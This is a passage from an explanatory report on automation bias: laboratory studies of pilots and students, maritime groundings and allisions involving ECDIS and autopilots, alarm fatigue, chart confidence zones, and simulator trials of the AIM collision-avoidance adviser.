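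A pilot with a phantom memory might never have looked at the other indicators, or might have looked and seen what he expected. Asking him would not settle which happened, because he sincerely believes that he checked. Interviews after an accident are therefore less reliable than they seem, even when nobody is lying. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C, but the comparison cannot have had the result he described. Phantom memory is one possible explanation, though nothing in the NTSB's evidence could confirm it.

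Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the less experienced were more likely to follow it. These results are compatible if experience helps people recognize bad advice but also gives them more uneventful hours in which to stop checking. Neither study tested that explanation.

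### Two people watching the same screen

A bridge often has more than one person on it, and the second is supposed to catch what the first misses. If each of two people misses a fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they check independently and 1 if they always miss the same things.

Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, on the same kind of task as before. In each pair, the pilot held the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again failed to flag six events and gave six wrong directives.

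Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. On average, a pair or an individual missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events (1.85 in six) independently, both would miss the same event only about 9.5 per cent of the time, or roughly 0.6 events in six. If they also judged directives independently and either could veto a wrong one, the pair would follow about 1.8 instead of 3.25. The experiment was large enough to detect improvements of that size, but not necessarily a small one. In the formula, ρ was close to 1.

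Psychologists have known for a century that people often work harder when others are present, and Skitka had thought that a second student might make the first more vigilant. But people also tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one of their own, which is called social loafing. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

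Skitka also suggested to Aviation Today that people may put in less effort when their partner is a computer. If so, a student working alone with the aid would already be part of a team of two, and adding a human partner would only increase the team to three.

The gauges were always right and both students could see them, so bad instruments do not explain the pairs' failure. A bridge team may not have reliable instruments. On the *Royal Majesty*, every officer took the position from the same faulty receiver. Mosier argues that pilots in a modern cockpit judge their situation largely by whether the displays are consistent with one another. This check works only if the displays can differ when one is wrong. When two people share a source of error, more effort does not lower the correlation between their errors (ρ), so one of them has to check a different source.

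A bridge differs most from the experiment in having a lookout who watches something other than the display. Skitka's co-pilot was busy with arithmetic, whereas a lookout should have no competing duties and gets the evidence through the window. But the lookout reports to an officer who may be relying on the display. The team on the *Royal Majesty* had independent evidence from its lookouts but lost it when one person had to weigh it.

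Professional airline crews also made both kinds of error in a companion study that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 2001. Mosier reports phantom memories of the engine fire in this study too. Even with a colleague in the next seat, pilots remembered warnings that never appeared. The study tested only pairs, as Skitka notes, so on its own it cannot show whether a second pilot helped.

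Skitka's experiment also tested two remedies. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive, which made no difference. The experimenters also varied the instructions. Participants told that they could check the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer. A third group, who were also told what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them, followed 2.59. Even this explanation had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because people had no directive to remind them of the lesson when the aid missed an event.

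### Being accountable and feeling accountable

Holding individuals responsible might counter the carelessness that may come from sharing responsibility. Mosier and colleagues manipulated accountability directly in their 1998 study of pilots and found no significant effect on errors. However, pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had described the same pattern in students and commercial pilots.

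An employer can assign accountability much more easily than it can make someone feel it. Airline pilots already answer for their decisions to their company and the law, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little, and the same would be true of a ship's officer who signs the logbook. The link with felt accountability is also only a correlation. Conscientious people may both check more and feel more responsible, so persuading a careless officer to feel responsible might change nothing.

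### Nurses, drones and sonar

The early experiments used simple rule-based aids. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a 2025 experiment in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested an AI that predicts medical emergencies, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten patients from a display of vital signs, laboratory results and background details, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Sometimes they had only this display, and sometimes the AI added a percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care, notes pointing to the relevant data, or both.

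Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the least accurate predictions reduced it by more than 100 per cent. These percentages are changes in a score based on the concern ratings, not shares of people who followed the AI, so they cannot be compared with Skitka's error rates.

Participants followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the notes did not support it, which the researchers had not expected. A failure to search does not easily explain this, because the contrary evidence was on the same display and the AI had marked it. It looks more like participants deferred to the AI, or at least stopped reading once they had seen such a conspicuous bar. Skitka's students had weighed two sources sensibly when both came as plain sentences, so the way a machine presents its answer may determine how much weight people give the rest of the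 screen.

An aid that warns of collisions runs continuously, so the kind of error it tends to make matters as well as how often it errs. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, use a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to examine how an imperfect aid's "error bias", its tendency towards one kind of error, affects people's trust in it and dependence on it. Earlier drone research supplies the prediction that false alarms make operators comply less and misses make them rely less. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, worked from this premise and had participants fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems.

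If that is right, a single measure of trust is too coarse. An operator might respond slowly to a warning and still take silence to mean safety, and a middling trust score would hide both. But Dixon's gauge experiment with Wickens and McCarley had already found that the two responses were not fully separate, because false alarms also made people keep checking when the alarm was quiet.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked participants to find mines in sonar images, first with no aid and then with an automatic recognition system set to a lower or a higher rate of false alarms. They told only one of two groups that the rate had changed. Designers often accept many false alarms in such systems to avoid missing a mine. A watch officer makes a similar choice when setting the distance and time limits for a collision alarm, because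 wider limits produce more needless alarms but miss fewer dangers. The officer on the next watch inherits the settings and may not know whether they make false alarms or missed warnings more likely.

### How far the results carry to a ship

In 2018, *Managing Maritime Safety*, edited by Helle Oltedal and Margareta Lützhöft, listed automation bias among several human problems that nobody had yet investigated for marine automation or navigation. Nautical laboratory experiments have followed, but the basic findings still come from studies of aviation and of students.

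The professional pilots are the closest match to a watch officer in training and responsibility, but their engine fire is a poor match for a collision at sea because a fire warning demands a quick decision. In the crossing encounter worked through earlier, the officer had 18 minutes, more than a hundred times as long as a needle stayed in the red on Skitka's gauges. Time seems to help. In a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots whose information conflicted took longer to diagnose the problem and double-checked more. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate. An officer with more time should therefore do better than the laboratory figures suggest, provided that something prompts the officer to use it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a day and a half to notice their error and did not.

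Faults were also far more common in the laboratory than at sea. Skitka's students met one about every five and a half minutes, so they had many chances to learn that the aid made mistakes, but they still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce. An officer may go months without a serious fault. That probably makes the first one harder to catch, although none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

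The contrary evidence was also easier to find in the experiments than on a ship's bridge. Skitka's gauges were on the same screen as the aid's messages and marked danger in red, and the students knew they were never wrong. A navigator has to assemble the evidence from the radar, the echo sounder and the view outside, none of which is perfect, and some of it may be on a display that is switched off or set to the wrong range. An officer who checks may therefore find only a reason for doubt, whereas the students would have found the answer. An officer who is alone and busy may also fail to check because of the workload. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call an error automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it, and in that case a second watchkeeper could help after all by taking some of the work.

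## Electronic charts: the Radiance of the Seas and the ECDIS study

On the morning of 9 May 2022, the cruise ship *Radiance of the Seas* struck the end of a pier near Sitka, Alaska, while turning to back into its berth. The sky was clear and visibility was 10 miles. None of the 2,161 people on board was hurt, but the damage to the pier came to about $2.1 million. The terminal had lengthened the pier by 395 feet (120 metres) a year earlier, but the ship's ECDIS still showed it at its old length.

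### Three failures at Sitka

The first failure was in the chart, which did not show the extension to the terminal's pier. The NTSB's *Contact of Cruise Ship Radiance of the Seas* (2023) explains that nobody told the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which maintains US coastal charts, that the extension was finished. Neither the building permit nor any regulation required the terminal to notify NOAA. The terminal applied to the Coast Guard for lights on the two new mooring dolphins, the piled structures at the end of the pier to which ships tie up, but the lights were never added to the chart or the official list. NOAA learned of the extension from the investigators and corrected the chart four months after the accident.

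The accident could have been avoided despite the wrong chart, because the correct information had reached the ship by other routes. The port had sent the cruise line a new mooring plan, which the company passed on to its ships. One of the pilots on the bridge knew about the extension but did not mention it. He may have assumed that the chart showed it, though the NTSB does not say so. The same master had also berthed at the pier a week earlier, but on its other side, where the ship did not have to turn first.

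The second failure was a commission error. The officers used ECDIS to choose where to turn the 293-metre ship through about 180 degrees. The master began the turn 0.37 miles from the pier while still moving ahead at about 6 knots, fast enough to cover the length of the extension in 39 seconds. ECDIS could lay the radar picture over the chart, and a recording from two minutes into the turn shows the pier's echo extending well past the end of the charted pier. None of the nine people on the bridge reported the mismatch or the extra structure in plain view ahead. Nobody used the radar scanner or the camera fitted on the stern for this kind of manoeuvre. The staff captain was using a different camera, which froze during the turn.

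At Sitka, two independent sources, the radar and the electronic chart, disagreed on one screen, unlike the position displays on the *Royal Majesty*, which agreed because they shared a faulty source. The disagreement still did not alert the bridge team. The NTSB concluded that the team either was not using the radar or was not paying attention to it. Nothing suggests that anyone saw the radar echo and chose to believe the chart, so the team seems to have failed to check the evidence rather than deferred to the machine.

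The third failure was a misunderstanding between two people and did not involve automation. Once the turn began, the first officer stopped calling out distances from ECDIS, and the master relied on the ECDIS display beside him and on radio reports from the bosun at the stern. The bosun reported 56 metres, then about half a minute later 35 metres "and closing". He meant his distance from the nearest dolphin, but the master thought he meant the clearance that would remain as the stern swung past. The difference is the same as that between a ship's present range and its CPA. A clearance of 35 metres would have been acceptable, but a distance of 35 metres and shrinking called for immediate action. The ship hit the dolphin 22 seconds after the second report.

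The NTSB lists over-reliance on the electronic chart and the misunderstood distances as the probable cause, and the unreported extension as a contributing factor. The misunderstanding probably mattered least, because even a correctly understood call would have given the master at most 52 seconds to stop the swing of a ship almost 300 metres long. A correct chart or a look at the radar echo would have moved the turn to a safer place.

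### Two watchkeepers who had been warned

Nobody warned the master at Sitka that his navigational picture was wrong, but the officer on the small cargo ship *Priscilla* received two warnings by radio. *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Priscilla* (2019), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), includes transcripts of both.

The officer took over the watch alone at 02:00 on 18 July 2018, as the ship approached the Pentland Firth, north of the Scottish mainland. The autopilot was following the ECDIS route and so correcting for the tide. He switched to a simpler autopilot that only held a compass heading, and the tide carried the ship south while he sat out of reach of the ECDIS and the radars, watching music videos on his phone. At about 04:00 he saw on the radar that the ship was off its track with two islands ahead, and he decided to steer between them. He did not check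 the ECDIS, where the chart showed a reef between the islands that was under water and so did not appear on radar.

At 04:31 the coastguard in Shetland told the officer that the Pentland Skerries were two miles ahead and that he seemed to be on a collision course. He replied that "we are seeing what you are seeing", promised to alter course and kept going. He could already see the islands on his radar, and nothing in the call conflicted with his plan. Eight minutes later a traffic controller in Orkney used the word "warning" and said that the ship was running onto rocks, with clear water to the south. The officer added the chart to his radar display only after this warning, and then saw the reef. He was disoriented by now and turned hard to starboard, away from the clear water. The ship grounded at 04:43.

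*An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers* (Chan, Pazouki and Norman, 2020) attributes the grounding to automation complacency, along with fatigue, boredom and the failure to use the available aids. Complacency fairly describes the two hours in which the watchkeeper monitored nothing, but it does not explain his choice at 04:00 to rely on one accurate instrument for something it could not detect. The autopilot mode he had switched off would have kept the ship on its route, and the ECDIS he ignored would have shown him the reef.

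The watchkeeper on the landing craft *Lauren Hansen* did notice the fault. *Grounding of the landing craft Lauren Hansen* (2018), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes an autopilot that had applied port rudder for no reason as the vessel left Darwin on 10 April 2018. The chief mate knew this when he took over the watch. Shortly after 02:13 the next morning, less than a mile off Melville Island, the vessel unexpectedly began turning to port, towards the land. No alarm sounded, but the mate saw the turn on the chart plotter and radar. He reduced power and telephoned the master, then went down a deck to fetch him when he got no answer. He left the autopilot engaged, and it was still steering when the vessel ran aground.

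To take control, he needed to press one button and steer with a joystick. He knew the procedure, but he had been awake for about 20 hours, and the ATSB suggests that low alertness played a part. It also cites the scallop dredger *St Apollo*, whose watchkeeper in 2015 reported an unexpected turn under autopilot, slowed the engine, left the wheelhouse to call the skipper and ran aground in much the same way. Neither man missed the problem because an alarm failed to sound, and neither believed a false display, so the usual definitions of omission and commission errors fit badly. A display that makes faults easier to see would have done little to help either man. Staying farther from land would have helped the *Lauren Hansen*. The recommended track on the chart was about 9 miles from land, nearly an hour away at the vessel's speed.

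### What investigators saw on 31 ships

By 2017 the MAIB had investigated a series of groundings in which the crew navigated by ECDIS but made little use of its features. In one, the bulk carrier *Muros* ran onto a sandbank off the English coast in 2016. According to gCaptain (2017), a shipping news site, the MAIB found that the safeguards against grounding had been "either overlooked, disabled or ignored". The agency made no recommendations and started a study of how crews used ECDIS in general. In a joint statement on *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the MAIB and its Danish counterpart, the DMAIB, said they wanted to know whether the accident findings held for the wider industry.

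The MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) drew on interviews with 155 ECDIS users and observations aboard 31 ships of various types during voyages in European waters between February and July 2018. The interviews were semi-structured, so the study can describe practices and the reasons users gave for them, but not how common each practice is worldwide.

Users agreed that the main benefit of ECDIS was seeing the ship's position on the chart continuously instead of plotting it at intervals. Their complaints in the full report, the DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, were mostly about alarms. Crews coped by leaving alarm limits unset, muting the sound, or physically disabling the sounder when the software did not let them mute it.

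Many of these alarms come from the safety contour, the line that ECDIS draws between water it treats as safe and unsafe. The officer enters a depth, but the system can draw the line only along a contour that is already in the chart. If a ship needs 12 metres and the chart has contours at 10 and 20, ECDIS uses the 20-metre contour and treats all shallower water as unsafe, including water between 12 and 20 metres that is deep enough for the ship. Some users devised workarounds and others ignored the safety contour. The automatic check of a planned route also listed so many minor warnings that some planners skipped it and checked the route by eye.

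Menus were another obstacle. Most users handled the everyday functions confidently but struggled to explain the safety settings, and some planners did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth, which controls how individual soundings appear. Some avoided changing a setting in case they could not restore it. *From Paper to Digital*, a questionnaire study of 154 active seafarers, found that most thought ECDIS improved safety, but it raised similar concerns about training and the inconsistent use of the safety contour.

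Some masters and pilots complained of "overreliance", usually meaning that officers looked at the screen and not out of the window. The observers' findings were more mixed. In open water, officers seldom looked at ECDIS because it showed little. Some said they looked outside more than before, since they no longer had to walk to the chart table. Officers became absorbed in the display when the situation became busy, as at Sitka. Some also appeared to accept the CPA calculated from AIS without question when judging the risk of collision.

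The system's reliability weakened checks on the ship's position. Officers who plotted a bearing or radar range by hand almost never found a discrepancy, so some thought this was a waste of time. Only those who had encountered a bad chart or a disrupted satellite signal fully understood why it mattered. Many preferred the radar overlay, which shows at a glance whether the coastlines on the radar and the chart match. Some port inspectors did not accept the overlay as a position check. The MAIB and DMAIB argue that they should, and the case for it is good, although at Sitka the overlay was available and nobody acted on it.

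The study also says that watchkeepers' paper-chart skills are eroding, though interviews over six months cannot measure such a loss.

The MAIB and DMAIB made no formal recommendations. They doubt that reprimanding officers for over-reliance will work if the design of the equipment causes it. Their evidence on alarms supports this view well, since crews on different ships with different ECDIS models had developed the same coping strategies.

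### When most alarms are false

An officer who silences a true alarm and does not act on it makes the opposite of a commission error. Frequent false alarms make this mistake likely even when the officer is behaving sensibly.

Suppose a ship passes 1,000 charted features on a voyage, and only two of them call for action. ECDIS sounds for both, and also for one in ten of the harmless ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

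P(real | alarm) = 2 / (2 + 0.1 × 998) ≈ 0.02.

The officer hears about 102 alarms and can silence 100 of them without consequence. Investigating each one takes attention from traffic or steering, and the officer nearly always finds nothing. The officer therefore learns to ignore the alarm, even though it detects every real danger.

In a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners, which the joint study quotes, 45 per cent of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating because the alarms kept sounding for no apparent reason. Among third officers, usually the most junior, 60 per cent agreed. The survey recorded opinions about what crews do and did not count alarms. By contrast, the students in Dixon's gauge experiment heeded nearly all the true alarms from a false-alarm-prone aid, but more than half of its alarms were true, and the students had only one other task.

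Disabling the alarm creates a second problem. A silent ECDIS normally means that the system has found no danger within the limits set. With the sounder off, the system is silent even when it has found danger, and the next officer on watch cannot hear the difference. Silencing the alarm because of too many false alarms can therefore lead to an omission error hours later. The joint study lists 15 groundings from 2008 to 2017 to which the set-up or use of ECDIS contributed. In seven, the audible alarm was disabled, muted or not working, and in an eighth it was either unset or failed to sound. On the container ship *Umm Salal*, the crew had switched the alarm off to stop it sounding continuously. The ship grounded off Malaysia in 2017 while the officer was concentrating on traffic.

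Alarms are most frequent in harbour approaches, where a pilot and several officers are already watching the navigation. They are rarer and more useful when one tired officer is alone off a coast at night. The MAIB and DMAIB found it hard to understand why crews disabled alarms in that situation too. One likely reason is that nobody turns them back on, as happened with the depth alarm on the *Royal Majesty*. Officers who fear losing their settings have a further reason to leave the alarms off.

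Fewer alarms will not help if the remaining ones come too late. On the *Priscilla*, nobody had set a safety corridor, the band on either side of the route that triggers an alarm when the ship leaves it. The depth alarm worked, but it was set to the 10-metre contour and sounded only seconds before the ship hit the rocks. The MAIB thought the 20-metre contour would have been more helpful, but that sort of setting produces nuisance alarms elsewhere. Officers therefore have to adjust it during the voyage, and the joint study found that few did.

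### Zones of confidence

A chart can look equally precise everywhere, even if surveyors mapped one part with modern sonar and another with a weighted line a century ago. Electronic charts therefore display a confidence grade for each area of sea, called a category of zone of confidence (CATZOC), which describes the quality of the underlying survey. The International Hydrographic Organization defines the limits for each grade, and the last column of the table below shows them for a charted depth of 20 metres.

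| Grade | Symbol | Position error | Depth error | Depth error at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Six stars | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | 0.7 m |
| A2 | Five stars | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.4 m |
| B | Four stars | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.4 m |
| C | Three stars | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | 3 m |
| D | Two stars | Worse than C | Worse than C | Over 3 m |
| U | Letter U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Unknown |

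The true depth can be more or less than the charted depth, so 20 metres on the chart could be 17 in a zone graded C. Grades A2 and B allow the same depth error, but of the two, only A2 requires a search of the whole seabed, so an uncharted rock is more likely in a B zone.

ECDIS shows the survey-quality grades as symbols across the sea, but the officer has to switch them on, and they add to the clutter. More importantly, the alarms on current systems do not use the grades, so ECDIS treats a 20-metre contour from a poor survey exactly like one from an excellent survey. The officer must look up the grade, work out the possible error and enter a larger safety margin by hand.

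The joint study suggests that many are not equipped to do this. It found that users had gaps in their knowledge of how accurate the chart data was and where it came from, and unfounded confidence in what the screen displayed. It did not count how often officers consulted the grades. However, the groundings it lists show that knowing the grade is not always enough. The master and navigator of the *Nova Cura* had judged the grade to be U before the ship hit a wrongly charted reef in Greece in 2016. Dutch investigators concluded that the modern look of ECDIS hid its dependence on unreliable charts. The grade can also be wrong. When the *Universal Durban* grounded in Indonesia in 2017, the chart's errors were larger than its published grade allowed, so an officer who had allowed for the stated error would still have had too little margin.

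Ships also sail in unsurveyed waters. The Australian research ship *Nuyina* briefly touched bottom off Heard Island in October 2025, close to an area of uncharted seafloor, according to a preliminary ATSB (2026) report that contains no findings. According to gCaptain's *ATSB preliminary report sheds light on research icebreaker's grounding off Heard Island*, the crew had switched off the navigational echo sounders to avoid interference with survey equipment. A scientific sonar was still measuring the depth, but it was not connected to ECDIS and so could not trigger an alarm.

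A newer family of standards, S-100, changes what a chart can contain. Ships have been able to install ECDIS built to it since January 2026, and new installations must comply from 2029. S-100 charts keep the zones of confidence and can also record separately how uncertain the depths are and whether the survey covered the whole seabed. A companion product, S-102, supplies a dense grid of depths and can record the uncertainty of each one. The MAIB and DMAIB expect the grid to let ECDIS draw a contour at the depth a ship needs, 12 metres in the earlier example, which would remove one large source of false alarms. They add that ECDIS could take the confidence grades into account when drawing the contour.

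The improvement will come first where modern surveys exist, mostly in waters whose charts are already good. It would not have helped at Sitka, because zones of confidence grade the seabed survey, not the charting of piers, and the new format could not have shown a pier extension that nobody had reported.

### Passive navigation, and the voyages nobody investigates

Kaci and Sharma (2026), in *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, looked for common patterns in 30 official reports, mainly from the MAIB, on groundings since 2012. They broke the accidents into 569 decision points, moments at which someone did or failed to do something that affected the ship's safety. For each, they recorded whether factors such as fatigue, miscommunication or over-reliance were present. They then used principal component analysis to find which factors tended to vary together.

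Two combinations of factors accounted for 63 per cent of the variation. The published figures imply that the analysis used eleven factors. If those factors had been unrelated, two combinations would have accounted for about 18 per cent. Kaci and Sharma call the stronger combination "passive navigation". It includes a single watchkeeper, omitted decisions, unused information and over-reliance on automation. The other, "overloaded navigation", includes task overload, poor communication, delayed decisions and juniors' reluctance to challenge seniors. A second statistical method gave the same two groups.

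The *Priscilla* is close to a pure case of passive navigation. The *Radiance of the Seas* case is harder to classify because it involved unused information, over-reliance, and misunderstandings between people on a crowded bridge.

Kaci and Sharma go too far in saying they have proven that groundings are not random events. The 569 decision points come from 30 accidents, about 19 from each. A lone watchkeeper is probably alone at most of the decision points in an accident, so a few long reports could produce much of the correlation. Some factors also overlap by definition, because an officer who does not use the available information will usually omit a decision that depended on it. Judgements of "over-reliance" in the data also depend partly on hindsight. The pattern is a reasonable guide to what a bridge alarm might detect, such as long periods under automatic steering in which nobody touches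 the chart display, but it has not been tested on voyages that ended safely.

That omission matters for any attempt to measure risk from accidents. In its *Priscilla* report, the MAIB counted 194 groundings of small cargo ships in UK waters between 2008 and 2017. It had fully investigated nine of them, six of which happened on passage. In five of those six, the crew had switched off the bridge watch alarm, which sounds unless the officer resets it every few minutes, and had posted no lookout. Five in six sounds damning, but its meaning depends on how many similar ships sail that way without grounding:

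| Share of all such ships sailing with the alarm off and no lookout | Implied risk of grounding compared with other ships |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45 times as high |
| 50% | 5 times as high |
| 83% | The same |

Nobody has the figure for the first column, and six accidents would be too few for a firm estimate even if someone did.

The rate of automation bias is even harder to obtain. It is the number of times officers followed a wrong display, or missed what it left out, divided by the number of times a display was wrong. Accident reports include a few cases in which officers were misled, but almost none in which an officer noticed the error and corrected it. They also leave out errors that did no harm. On 2 May 2022, a week before the accident, the *Radiance of the Seas* berthed safely at the same pier with the same wrong chart, and nobody on the bridge noticed that the pier was 120 metres longer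 than charted. That visit is on record only because of the later accident.

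## Navigators given manoeuvre advice, shared routes and reasons in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can record every suggestion a tool makes and what the navigator does next, which they can't do with accident reports. These records measure automation bias only if some of the suggestions are wrong and the researchers know which ones. Most trials with navigators had other aims, such as learning whether navigators liked or understood a tool. We can't learn much from those findings about whether navigators reject wrong advice, because a navigator can like a tool, understand its reasons and still follow its wrong advice.

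### How AIM produces a suggestion

Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, report a trial of Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. AIM uses the ship's own movement, its planned route, the chart, the movements of other ships, and how quickly the ship can turn and stop. It looks for a change of course or speed that keeps every other ship outside a set distance, assuming they all hold their present course and speed. Wärtsilä did not disclose the algorithm, saying only that it draws on the COLREGs, the need to avoid grounding, and statistics on how ships normally behave. In the trial, AIM's data on other ships came only from AIS because the team could not connect the radar.

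The screen highlights one primary suggestion and shows alternatives beside it. A "play ahead" function animates the result, again with the other ships on straight tracks. If the officer accepts a change of course, which takes one click, it becomes part of the ship's route, and an autopilot in track mode carries it out.

For the trial, the researchers set AIM to make a suggestion when another ship would pass within 0.5 miles in the next 24 minutes. This time limit affects the advice itself. Suppose two ships approach exactly head-on, each at speed v, and one turns through an angle θ at a time t before they would meet. They will pass at a distance of

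CPA = 2vt sin(θ/2).

At 12 knots, a 6° turn made 24 minutes ahead gives half a mile of clearance, but a turn made six minutes ahead must be 24° to give the same clearance. A give-way ship should act both early and substantially, and the 6° turn, though early, may be too small for the officer on the other ship to notice. An officer who disagrees with AIM may therefore be disagreeing only with its setting.

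### What the navigators planned and did

The 19 participants were seven fourth-year students, four instructors, three serving officers, two pilots and three others. All were Swedish men, and none had a negative attitude to decision support beforehand. They sailed in groups of three, each on his own bridge in the same traffic, so each man's decisions changed the problem for the other two. The three scenarios lasted about 25 minutes each, in clear weather without wind or current. Everyone sailed some scenarios with AIM and others without, but nobody sailed the same one twice. Counting each bridge separately, there were 30 trials without AIM and 33 with it. (Nineteen people sailing three scenarios each would make only 57, and the comparisons of plans and tracks cover between 55 and 58.)

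Before each run, the navigators wrote down what they intended to do and what they expected the other two ships to do. Weber and colleagues compared these plans with AIM's first suggestion and with the recorded tracks. In the table, a partial match with AIM means the same kind of manoeuvre as AIM suggested, but later and larger.

| Comparison | Close match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
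| Navigator's plan and AIM's primary suggestion | 17 | 23 | 15 |
| Navigator's plan and his actual track | 33 | 18 | 7 |
| Expected and actual behaviour of another ship | 48 | 19 | 42 |

The navigators' plans agreed at least partly with AIM in 40 of 55 cases. The navigators were rather bad at predicting what other ships would do, but this seldom disrupted their plans. A navigator who expects a ship to turn and sees it slow down instead may not need to do anything differently.

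Weber and colleagues also looked for signs that AIM had changed what people did. They judged its influence likely in 11 of 29 aided runs, because the navigator had departed from his plan and done what AIM suggested. They found no influence in 16 runs and could not decide about the other two.

Probably fewer than eleven navigators changed their minds. The track bore no resemblance to the plan in only seven of all 58 runs, so at least four of the eleven counted as influenced still did something like what they had intended, though AIM may have altered the timing or size of their manoeuvre. The comparison of plans with tracks also pools aided and unaided runs, so it cannot show whether navigators with AIM changed their plans more often than those without. Some who changed their minds would have done what AIM suggested anyway, since an encounter offers only a few sensible manoeuvres.

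The count of influenced runs could also be too low, because Weber and colleagues give two accounts of when the navigators wrote their plans. In one, the instructor switched AIM on only after the plans were written, while in the other, AIM was among the sources the navigators could consult. If they could see its suggestion while planning, some of the agreement in the aided runs may be copying, which the count would not include.

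This trial included no deliberately wrong advice, but one suggestion came close to being wrong. In the scenario set off Halland, on the Swedish coast, the ship Alpha was overtaking another, Charlie, with land to starboard. A third ship, Bravo, was approaching from ahead, 12 miles away. AIM's primary suggestion to Alpha was a turn to port. It suggested that Bravo turn to starboard, as the rules require of both ships in a head-on meeting. Because Alpha and Bravo were facing each other, these turns would have taken them towards the same side, so each suggestion made sense only if the other ship held its course.

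Only one participant had considered the port turn, but Weber and colleagues do not call it an error. They note that the rules arguably do not yet apply at 12 miles, and that a turn away from land and traffic could count as good seamanship. Most participants on Alpha seem to have relied on Bravo to turn far enough to give them room, which may itself break the rules. Because several manoeuvres may be acceptable, anyone who wants to plant wrong advice in a collision-avoidance trial needs experts to agree beforehand on which suggestions a navigator should reject.

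### First impressions of an adviser

After the simulator runs, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) interviewed each group of three participants together. Their paper, *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, reports that participants saw AIM as an adviser they could check their own plans against. One called it his "buddy" and another felt for a moment that he had a co-pilot. They valued the play-ahead function most, and nearly everyone found the tool easy to use. They also called it blunt, because it accounts only for their own ship's encounters and not for those between other ships. Some worried that less skilled officers would stop thinking for themselves.

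Some participants misread the screen. AIM's options can include a full turn meant for emergencies, but it was not labelled that way, and a few participants took it for an ordinary alternative. Others, on a ship that had to stand on, did not understand why AIM suggested any manoeuvre. AIM was showing a last resort, to begin after the ship had held its course and speed for at least 15 minutes and only if the other ships had done nothing. Either misunderstanding could lead to a commission error even though AIM had calculated correctly.

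The interviews also suggest that an adviser's early suggestions shape an officer's attitude to it. When AIM disagreed with participants' plans early in a scenario, they tended to criticize it strongly and soon disregard it, and some called it potentially dangerous. They seemed more willing to tolerate later mismatches if its early suggestions had matched their plans.

It is partly reasonable for a navigator to trust a tool less after one odd suggestion. Suppose he thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be good (right 95 per cent of the time) or poor (right 60 per cent of the time), and that he himself is right 90 per cent of the time. For simplicity, assume that each encounter has one right and one wrong manoeuvre, and that his errors are unrelated to the adviser's. A good adviser would then agree with him 86 per cent of the time and a poor one 58 per cent. His confidence that the adviser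 is good should rise from 50 to 60 per cent after one match but fall to 25 per cent after one mismatch, so losing trust after a single disagreement is roughly in proportion to the evidence.

But after one match and one mismatch, his confidence should be 33 per cent whichever came first. If the participants described themselves accurately, order did matter to them, and attention may explain why. A navigator who has decided that a tool is unreliable stops looking at it, so he misses any good suggestions that follow. One who has found it reliable keeps looking at its suggestions but may stop checking them, and could then make a commission error.

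An early match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the navigator's errors and AIM's are not fully independent. Weber and colleagues observed that participants, like AIM, seemed to plan as if other ships would hold their course, though participants waited longer than AIM before acting.

Participants' first impression of AIM may also depend on its time limit. The researchers set this to 24 minutes partly so that AIM would have a suggestion ready when each exercise began, but many participants preferred to act later and more boldly. With a shorter limit, more of them might have agreed with its first suggestion. On a working ship, whoever last adjusted the limits could therefore influence the next officer's first impression of the tool.

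The evidence for this mechanism is limited. It comes from group discussions after participants had used a new tool for one morning or afternoon, and nobody counted how many mismatches they tolerated. An experiment could test the mechanism directly by giving every navigator the same bad suggestion, some at the start and others after several good suggestions.

### When ships share their routes

Several AIM participants wanted ships to exchange their planned routes, which would remove the need to assume that everyone sails straight on. Aylward, Weber and colleagues had already tested this with 24 experienced navigators, half in Gothenburg and half in Southampton (*Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, 2020). Each ship broadcast its next seven waypoints over AIS, and the routes appeared on the other ships' ECDIS. A further layer predicted where two ships would meet if both kept to their routes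 and present speeds. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, had worried that officers would judge the risk of collision from these routes instead of from the radar and the view outside.

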